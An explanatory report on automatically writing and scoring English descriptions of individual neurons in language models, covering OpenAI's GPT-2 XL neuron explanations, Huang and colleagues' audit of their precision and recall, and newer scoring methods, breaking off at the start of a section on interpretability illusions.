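# Explaining neural networks in English, one neuron at a time: is it the right medium and the right unit?

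## What a neuron is, and the two questions about explaining it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers can inspect every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabeled, and nobody wrote down the rules they implement together. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules. One common method is to give each neuron a short English description of what makes it respond, such as "years in the 1980s".

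Researchers did this by hand until Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and score how well each description matched the neuron's behaviour. OpenAI, where they worked, released the descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Later that year, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited some of the best-scoring descriptions and found high error rates even among these. They ended by asking whether English is a good medium for such explanations and whether the single neuron is the right thing to explain.

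### Inside an MLP layer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all information passes between layers.

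The layers alternate between two types. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token's vector separately and contain the neurons this report is about.

A single MLP neuron does very little. It takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the residual stream, multiplies each coordinate by a weight of its own, and adds up the results to get one number. It then passes that number through a nonlinearity, $f$. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. What comes out is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Each neuron also has a vector of output weights. The activation multiplies this vector, and the product goes back into the residual stream. With $\mathbf{k}_i$ for the input weights of neuron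 $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ for its output weights, and leaving out constant terms, the whole layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad a_i = f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i).$$

Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers $a_i$ at a layer, or for any other vector inside the model.

A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Its vectors have 1,024 coordinates and each MLP layer has 4,096 neurons, of which between 10% and 50% fire on a typical input. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that modern designs compute two weighted sums per neuron, pass one of them through a smooth relative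 of ReLU, and multiply the result by the other sum. The activation can then be well below zero, which makes the neuron add the negative of its output vector, so "fires" describes such a neuron less accurately than one with ReLU.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons to see what they respond to. They retrieved the 25 text openings from the training data that most activated each one, and asked graduate students in language processing to find patterns. A neuron in the last layer responded to passages about TV shows, and one in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Another neuron, in layer 15, has output weights that favour "part" as the next token, and 92% of the 50 openings that activate it most continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". A description of a neuron might therefore cover two things: what activates it and how it then affects the prediction.

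### Neurons, directions and features

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and that they behave as follows on texts that mention a year, a price, both or neither.

| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 | 2 × neuron 2 − neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a year | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| a price | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron detects years by itself. Neuron 1 fires more strongly on years but also fires on prices. But twice the first activation minus the second is 3 whenever the text mentions a year and 0 otherwise. A weighted combination like this is called a direction. The model can use it as easily as a single neuron, because the output weights already take weighted sums of all the neurons in the layer. A single neuron is also a direction, with weight one on itself and zero on every other neuron.

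"The text mentions a year" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, regardless of which neurons carry it. If years had produced activations of 3 and 0 in the two neurons, and prices 0 and 3, each feature would have had its own neuron. The definition doesn't require this, and a layer can even represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

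Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated features, as both neurons in the table do, and monosemantic when it responds to only one. Geva and colleagues' annotators found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, though some may well have been related.

There is still a reason to start with single neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron's sum separately, which makes the neurons distinct axes in the architecture and gives training some tendency to align features with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because if we rotated every vector in it and rotated the surrounding weight matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Its first coordinate is therefore no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. Even with a privileged basis, features may not align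 with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding neurons they could interpret.

This is also why it matters where in the layer one looks. Some earlier work used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a task where Llama 3.1 8B has to match a verb to its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many units to reproduce the model's behaviour when they used activations from before the mixing. They suspect the privileged basis is the reason. Here, "neuron" always means the unit before the mixing.

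### Two older views of the unit

The dispute over whether single units or combinations of units carry meaning began in neuroscience. In 1972 the neurophysiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He held that a percept corresponds to a small number of active high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review of memory research, traces two related ideas to the 1960s: Lettvin's "grandmother cell", which would respond to the image of one familiar person, and Konorski's "gnostic" cells, which would code categories of objects.

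Supporting evidence came much later, from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, a review of this work, describes a neuron that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Other neurons fired for a person's picture, written name and spoken name.

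One-phrase descriptions of these cells are not perfectly accurate, even though the cells look ideal for them. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and did not respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. A neuron that *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites for its response to Oprah Winfrey also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in *A theory of the brain*, fired for both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not for other landmarks. An experimenter who has shown a cell 87 pictures knows only how it responds to those pictures. The same problem arises with language models, which have far more possible inputs.

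The opposing view comes from the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes of Rumelhart, McClelland and their research group (1986). In the chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) use the term "local representation" for a scheme with one computing element per entity. They grant that this scheme is easy to understand and build, because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it, and they think this simplicity has led many people to assume that it must be the best scheme. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Paul Smolensky developed the position in 1988, arguing that our concepts correspond to patterns over many units and that individual units are below the level at which concepts apply.

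The layer of years and prices would be unusual on Barlow's view but normal on the distributed view, which implies that looking for the meaning of neuron 1 is misguided. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are the right unit. Huang and colleagues doubt that they are, citing the 1986 volumes and Smolensky. Arora and colleagues also start from Smolensky, but argue that neurons work better as units than most of the field has assumed.

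### What a description is for

Huang and colleagues mention safety assessment, bias detection and model editing as practical uses for descriptions of a model's internals. In each case, somebody acts on the description, and the action goes wrong if the description predicts badly.

OpenAI's motive was safety assessment, since a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. A reviewer might be reassured when a neuron described as "requests for dangerous chemicals" doesn't fire. That reassurance is justified only if the neuron fires on all such requests, including those worded in ways the description's author never saw. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only record a correlation.

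Suppose an auditor looking for bias finds a neuron that fires on women's names in a model that screens job applications. This shows that the network encodes gender there, but a network can encode a property without using it. The auditor also needs to know whether changing the neuron's activation would change the model's decision.

Model editing depends almost entirely on this second kind of prediction, since the editor changes some weights and expects one behaviour to change and the rest to stay the same. OpenAI gives an example of a description that is accurate but useless for this purpose. A neuron that fires on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Fires on periods" is true in both cases, but switching the neuron off would do different damage in each.

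A useful description therefore has to predict when the neuron fires, how changing its value affects the output, or, for some uses, both. Huang and colleagues test the two kinds of prediction separately.

### The medium and the unit

In their words, the first question is "is natural language a good vehicle for model explanations?" and the second is "are neurons appropriate units to analyze?" They lean towards no on both. English is accessible and expressive, but they consider its vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context a serious problem when people base technical decisions on a description. They think individual neurons may contain useful signals, but that the important structure is probably more distributed. They would prefer explanations that use a structured formalism, such as a programming language, to describe groups of neurons acting together.

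That proposal changes both the medium and the unit, although one can change either alone. Ye and colleagues, for example, keep English but use it to explain the features of sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A language model summarises in a phrase what a feature responds to, then uses that phrase to predict where the feature will fire in new text.

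One can also describe a neuron without English. Geva and colleagues multiply a neuron's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into next-token scores. This ranks every token in the vocabulary. In the lower ten layers, the top-ranked token almost never matched the token that followed the neuron's strongest example. In the upper layers, the match rate rose only to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

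Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, rather than neurons. They study very small models with no MLP layers and multiply out the weights. This gives them tables, not English descriptions, with entries of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, adjust the probability of C".

| | Neurons | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Bills and colleagues: GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL | Ye and colleagues: a language model's summaries of sparse autoencoder features |
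| **Formal description** | Geva and colleagues: a ranking of next tokens, computed from a neuron's output weights | Elhage and colleagues: tables of token-to-token effects for attention heads |

The two questions are easy to confuse because an explanation can fail through either the choice of unit or the wording. GPT-4 might describe neuron 1 from the invented layer above as "years". That description would fail on every text that mentions a price and no year, which could look like a weakness of English. But "years" is exactly right for the direction in the fourth column, so the problem is the unit. In other cases the wording is at fault. For a neuron that fires only on years, the description "numbers related to time" will score badly because it is unclear whether it includes 7:30 pm.

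Huang and colleagues' experiments fall mostly in the top left cell, with some tests on sets of neurons that have similar descriptions. Their low scores alone cannot show whether the medium or the unit is at fault. They argue against English more from reading the descriptions, several of which they find have no definite meaning. Separating the two questions by experiment requires holding one choice fixed and varying the other. Ye and colleagues vary the unit by putting neurons and learned features through the same summariser and the same prediction test, so a difference in score reflects the unit, or at least how well that summariser describes it.

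## How a description of a neuron is written and scored

A plausible description of a neuron is easy to write from the texts that activate it, but harder to evaluate. Bills and colleagues proposed giving the description to a reader who has never seen the neuron and measuring how well that reader predicts the neuron's activations on new text. In their method, language models both write the descriptions and make the predictions, which made it possible to score every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

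Automatic labelling of neurons began in computer vision. Network Dissection, summarised in Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, examined the images that most activate each neuron in networks that classify or generate scenes. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) labelled neurons with open-ended phrases rather than fixed categories such as colours and textures.

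### From excerpts to a score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, worked with OpenAI's code and describe the first step. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of GPT-2 XL's training text, each 64 tokens long, through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with an activation next to each. GPT-4, in the role of "explainer", answered with a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives an example: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". (The course notes of Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 texts and the top 20 instead.)

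In the second step, GPT-4 acts as a "simulator". It receives the description and an excerpt that the explainer did not receive, and it predicts an activation between 0 and 10 for each token without access to the real activations.

The third step compares the two sets of numbers. Write $a_t$ for the neuron's real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages. The simulation score is the correlation

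$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the predicted activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to years and half as strongly to prices. Here are invented activations for "In 1984 lunch cost $2", with each word as one token, and the activations a simulator might predict from two descriptions.

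| | In | 1984 | lunch | cost | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "years" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "years and prices" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For "years", the real activations average 3 and the predictions average 2. The products in the numerator add up to 70, and each sum of squares in the denominator is 80, so the score is 70/80, or about 0.88. This score is high for a description that misses one of the two things the neuron responds to. "Years and prices" scores only slightly better, about 0.92, because the phrase gives the simulator no indication that the neuron responds half as strongly to prices. Predictions of 0, 4, 0, 0 and 2 would have scored a perfect 1, since correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

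If the sentence had mentioned no price, "years" would also have scored 1. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of excerpts. Random excerpts are a poor choice on their own, because most neurons fire rarely, and if a neuron has the same activation on every token, there is no correlation to compute. Huang and colleagues report that the published scores rest on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. According to Atkinson and Feucht, this mixture gives more encouraging results than random text alone. They say the method's developers also used it because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that is true of all its behaviour, and they still wanted to know how well the method would work if somebody solved that problem.

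The mixture makes the test more forgiving. If the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly all reflect one of its meanings, a description of that meaning alone can score very well. OpenAI therefore claims only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

### Is the score measuring the right thing?

Bills and colleagues treated correlation as a cheap substitute for another measure, ablation scoring. For this, they run the model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and check how much the next-token predictions change. Then they do the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

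$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\;m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\;m(x)\big)\right]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, and the other two terms are its outputs with neuron $n$ set to the simulated values $s(x)$ or to its average $\mu$. $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. A score of 1 means that using the simulated values leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 means that it changes the output as much as using the constant average does. The authors found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score.

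Ablation scoring tests only whether the predicted activations are good enough to stand in for the real ones. A description could therefore pass without mentioning the neuron's effect on the output, although the method sounds like a test of that effect.

Another worry is that a description might help the simulator in a way that a person can't follow, since language models both write and score the descriptions. Such a description would score well but explain nothing. Bills and colleagues checked this with human raters, who preferred the descriptions that scored higher. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise a related objection in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Because the simulator is an opaque model, it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good description or from a simulator that is good at matching patterns.

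"Language models can explain neurons in language models" also includes a baseline without English, a lookup table of the neuron's average activation for each token. The table doesn't use context, so a description that predicts activations better than the table has captured something beyond the current token's identity. Dan Mossing, a co-author, compared neurons against token baselines to find less trivial ones, including some that respond to similes.

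### What GPT-4 managed in 2023

OpenAI found "over 1,000" neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. The two figures are compatible because "over 1,000" is a lower bound, though Feldhus and Kopf repeat it as 1,000. Even 1,700 is only 0.55% of the model's neurons. OpenAI says that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that there are many interesting neurons GPT-4 did not explain well.

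Typical scores were far lower. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 on the favourable mixture of top and random excerpts, compared with 0.718 for directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be easy to explain. Scores also fell with depth, and Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in early layers. When they used GPT-4 to describe ten random neurons from each of the 48 layers and GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the average score was 0.12.

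Some of this is the method's fault. Bills and colleagues paid contractors to write descriptions for comparison, and GPT-4's were worse. GPT-4 was also worse than people at the simulation step. That leaves room for better models to raise the scores without any change to the neurons or to the use of English. OpenAI reports that three changes did raise them:

- GPT-4 revised its descriptions. It proposed possible counterexamples, saw how the neuron responded to them, and rewrote the description accordingly.
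- More capable models wrote the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht describe this gain as slow.
- The authors trained the explained model with a different activation function, which amounts to changing the unit.

The size of the explained model mattered more, with scores dropping sharply as it grew. OpenAI thinks this may be because later layers are harder to explain. The drop is a problem because OpenAI hopes eventually to use the method on its largest models.

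Lee and colleagues tested whether the scores were low because GPT-4 had trouble reading the input. They replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt followed by its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the new format made no significant difference overall. A capable explainer could apparently handle the original format, so the low scores must have some other cause.

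The same paper shows that human ratings can be much more favourable than simulation scores. Five of its authors rated descriptions of neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, looking at displays of each neuron's activations. They gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5. Neurons chosen by the same rule averaged only about 0.23 in simulation. Part of the gap may come from using GPT-3.5 as the simulator, since it is weaker than GPT-4 at this task. But it is also easier to agree that a phrase fits the activations you are looking at than to predict activations from the phrase. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the highest-activating inputs, which a description is most likely to get right.

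The published data also contain a small error. In an August 2023 notice, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the project's maintainers disclosed that they had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the nonlinearity. In GPT-2 small, the median error in an activation was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. The maintainers considered the model's behaviour very similar with either version.

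### OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI warned that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short phrase to describe, either because the neuron represents many distinct concepts or because it represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A low simulation score doesn't show whether the problem is using neurons as the unit, as in the first case, or English as the medium, as in the second.

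The method describes what a neuron does, but not how it comes to do it. For example, "years in the 1980s" doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognise a year. OpenAI warned about unfamiliar text because of this gap. The procedure also takes a lot of computing power, since the simulator has to produce a number for every token of every scoring excerpt.

### Newer ways to write and test descriptions

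Simulation is still the standard test. Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies up to 2025 that use it, for neurons and for the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, still offers the original procedure on its *oai_token-act-pair* page, with newer explainers such as GPT-4o. Most changes since 2023 have been to who writes the description and what task the reader must perform with it.

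Bills and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without training it further. Choi and colleagues (2024), at Transluce, trained both the explainer and the simulator specifically for these tasks, which lets smaller models do the work and lowers the cost. Their explainer proposes several descriptions of each neuron, and they keep the one that best helps the simulator predict the neuron's activations. According to Feldhus and Kopf's survey, they applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, which is about five times the size of GPT-2 XL.

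The research group EleutherAI changed the test, arguing that simulation is too lenient towards broad descriptions. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall, because it covers everything the feature fires on, but low precision, because the feature does not fire on most uses of "stop". A simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. The description "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses the cases with "won't". Bills and colleagues had already found that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. Leo Gao was the first of them to notice this, and he also found a "don't stop" neuron in their data.

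*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers two tests that need less compute. In detection, a judge model reads the description and decides whether each passage should activate the feature. The judge gives one answer per passage instead of one number per token, so smaller and faster models can do the task. In fuzzing, according to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens should activate the feature. In passages that don't activate it, the highlighted tokens are random.

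Both tests are only as strict as their negative examples, the passages that shouldn't activate the feature. If these are random text, few will contain "stop", and the description "the word stop" will look almost perfectly precise. A test can catch the error only if it includes passages in which "stop" follows other words.

Atkinson and Feucht describe Summarize and Score, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues that tests a description on text written by a language model instead of collected passages. The model first summarises the short phrases that most activate a unit, then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is how much more strongly the unit responds to this text than to unrelated text, in standard deviations. On artificial units with known descriptions, the method recovered the right description 88% of the time, and about 67% when the researchers restricted the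 source text or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are inflated, because the source text came from the dataset that defined the units. The score shows whether text that fits the description activates the unit, but it can miss other kinds of text that also do. For example, the description "years" could score well for a unit that responds to both years and prices.

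An agent can test descriptions of a neuron by running its own experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht also cover, studies vision models and is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It starts with a question, such as what a neuron responds to, then generates or edits images, records the activations, and uses the results to choose its next experiment. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, MAIA can remove the grass from an image to see whether the activation changes. On artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from Hernandez and colleagues' one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools. MAIA extends the revision step that had already helped GPT-4 in 2023, and it addresses the weakness of descriptions based only on a neuron's strongest examples, but it can't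 help when a neuron has no short description.

### Scores in 2026

Recent scores are much higher than those of 2023, but this isn't evidence of progress in describing neurons, because the explained model, the unit, the judge and the choice of excerpts have all changed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions of SAE features in two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with Google's Gemini Flash as the judge. On Pythia, the average simulation score was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the collection of text, compared with 0.147 for GPT-2 XL's layer 10. Detection averaged between 0.66 and 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

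The main concern was whether a feature gets the same score twice. One part of the procedure was changed at a time to estimate what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score relative to the others. A value near 0, or a small negative one, means that a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. In each cell below, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

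| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The last row supports using English, at least when a language model reads the descriptions. Rewording a description barely changes its simulation or detection score, so these scores depend on what the description means. Fuzzing does badly even on this test, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

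The first row is more worrying because a new random sample of examples from the same text completely reshuffles the simulation scores. The ten best features in one sample have no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. The average scores hardly change, so they don't reveal this instability. Differences between collections of text are less worrying, since a feature for computer code should do poorly on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain why the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

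OpenAI's neuron scores may vary less than this, because half of the excerpts behind each score are the neuron's top examples rather than random ones. Still, OpenAI and Huang and colleagues both single out neurons by their scores, and if scores are noisy, a cutoff of 0.8 will let through some neurons that scored well only because of which excerpts were used. Those neurons would tend to score lower on new text, even with the same descriptions.

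## Testing whether a description predicts when a neuron fires

Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as "days of the week". The table lists several predictions a reader can draw from this phrase, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The neuron fires on text like the examples GPT-4 saw | It is silent on a new sentence that a person can't tell apart from those examples |
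| It fires on any text that fits the description | It is silent on "Thursday" in some other kind of sentence |
| It is silent on all other text | It fires on "Facebook" |
| It fires more strongly the better the text fits | It fires weakly on "Thursday" and strongly on "fortnight" |
| Changing its activation changes what the model predicts about weekdays | The model's output stays the same |

Huang and colleagues found a neuron with this description in GPT-2 XL. The neuron also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when "on" comes before them, and the weekdays it misses have no "on" before them. The description summarises some of the neuron's behaviour reasonably well, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict when the neuron fires. Testing the last prediction in the table requires interventions, which a later section covers.

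### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons fire on everything their descriptions cover and on nothing else. To make this precise, they treat a description $E$ as a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002". There is always another way to refer to a year, so the set is infinite and an experiment can only use a sample of it. The sample goes into a list of test strings $Q$, together with strings that don't fit the description, such as "pizza" and "$5.75". With $a(q)$ for the neuron's activation on string $q$, the claim is

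$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!] \qquad \text{for every } q \in Q.$$

Precision is the share of the strings a description covers that make the neuron fire, so it falls if the neuron doesn't fire on some of them. Recall is the share of the neuron's firing that the description covers, so it falls if the neuron also fires on strings the description doesn't cover. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

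The researchers drew 300 descriptions at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. To test recall, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the description. For descriptions about spelling, a simple program judged the strings instead, because language models don't see individual letters. The researchers also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

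Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. F1 fell to 0.00 when the researchers paired the descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions do contain information about when their neurons fire. But these were among OpenAI's best-scoring descriptions, and the neurons still did not fire on about a third of the strings they should have fired on. One neuron, described as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking. Descriptions of a word's form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

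When a neuron fired on something outside its description, the extra inputs were usually unrelated to the description but had something in common with each other, which points to a problem with using the neuron as the unit. But in at least 6 of the 100 cases that the researchers inspected, the neuron fired on the opposite of what the description covered. A neuron for "below" also fired on "above". For a neuron described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded about equally to both. "The size of a change" would have covered both, so this failure came from GPT-4 choosing too narrow a phrase rather than from the neuron or from English.

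Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons. They trained a probe to predict from the neurons' activations whether a string fits the description. The probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each neuron and a threshold. They used either random neurons or the neurons whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the one being tested.

| Number of neurons in the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
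|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| F1, neurons with the most similar descriptions | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them by description works barely better than choosing them at random. The researchers suspect that only the first few neurons chosen are relevant. The result would also fit the distributed view, in which information about most concepts is spread across the whole layer. But F1 is an awkward measure for this comparison because it has no fixed chance level. If half of the test strings fit the description, a probe that labels every string as a match scores 0.67. The 0.69 for random neurons may therefore be little evidence that they carry information about the concept.

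### How a half-wrong description can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to explain how descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8 can have an F1 of 0.56. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". It doesn't fire on half of what the description covers, so the description's precision is 0.5.

Of the ten excerpts behind OpenAI's score, the five with top activations all contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right. The error can come to light only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains it, the probability of this is

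$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test catches the error about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score.

The calculation is slightly unfair to OpenAI because it assumes that the top five excerpts never contain "2001", and a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 as well. The argument works better for things that rarely appear in the same passage. Still, OpenAI's method has a problem, because it chose excerpts based on the neuron and never on the description. Huang and colleagues choose sentences based on the description, so half the sentences in their precision test would contain "2001", and the neuron would not fire on any of them.

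### How much of the audit holds up

The audit counts any activation above zero as firing, but GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from excerpts with top activations, and OpenAI claimed only to explain those. If a neuron reached 8 on days of the week and 0.1 on many other words, "days of the week" would describe its strong activations perfectly but have very low recall in the audit. The recall of 0.50 therefore probably understates how well the descriptions cover strong activations, though the neuron for minor changes shows that some of the failures are real.

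The same objection doesn't explain the low precision, because a stricter threshold could only reduce the number of covered strings that count as firing. Precision would be 0.64 or lower at any threshold above zero. GPT-3.5's sentences may have been too artificial, and some neurons may need a richer context before they fire. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) criticises generated test sets on similar grounds, as typically small and often rigid in form or limited to particular words. But if a neuron responds to a word only in certain contexts, an accurate description would have to mention them.

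Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and simulation score, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 300 descriptions. Every description in the sample had already scored between 0.8 and 1, so the result shows only that, among descriptions above the cutoff, a higher score was no reason for more trust. The simulation score could still be informative over its full range, because a correlation within such a narrow band can be close to zero even when the score is informative overall.

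Puri and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compare high scorers with a random sample and don't depend on one threshold. They took 1,000 random neurons from a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with descriptions by the Transluce researchers, and measured three things:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes text from the description. Does this text activate the neuron more than random passages do?
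- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates existing passages for whether they contain the concept. Do those that contain it activate the neuron more?
- **Purity.** Are the neuron's strongest activations reserved for passages that contain the concept?

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, $|2P(a_c > a_n) - 1|$, where $a_c$ is the activation on a random text with the concept and $a_n$ is the activation on one without it. The result is 0 if the concept makes no difference and 1 if it completely separates the two groups of texts. Purity averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing a single activation level that counts as firing.

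The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Many had low purity, meaning they also fired strongly on text their descriptions didn't cover. This may partly reflect how Transluce trained its explainer, which learned from descriptions chosen for their simulation scores. Even so, the result supports the audit's main practical lesson that picking descriptions by simulation score is not a good way to find reliable ones. The exact F1 of 0.56 deserves less weight because it would change with the threshold.

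### One unit, several apparent meanings

Each of these tests needs a collection of text, and the choice of collection can change what a unit appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a 2018 language model, and looked at which sentences gave each unit its highest values.

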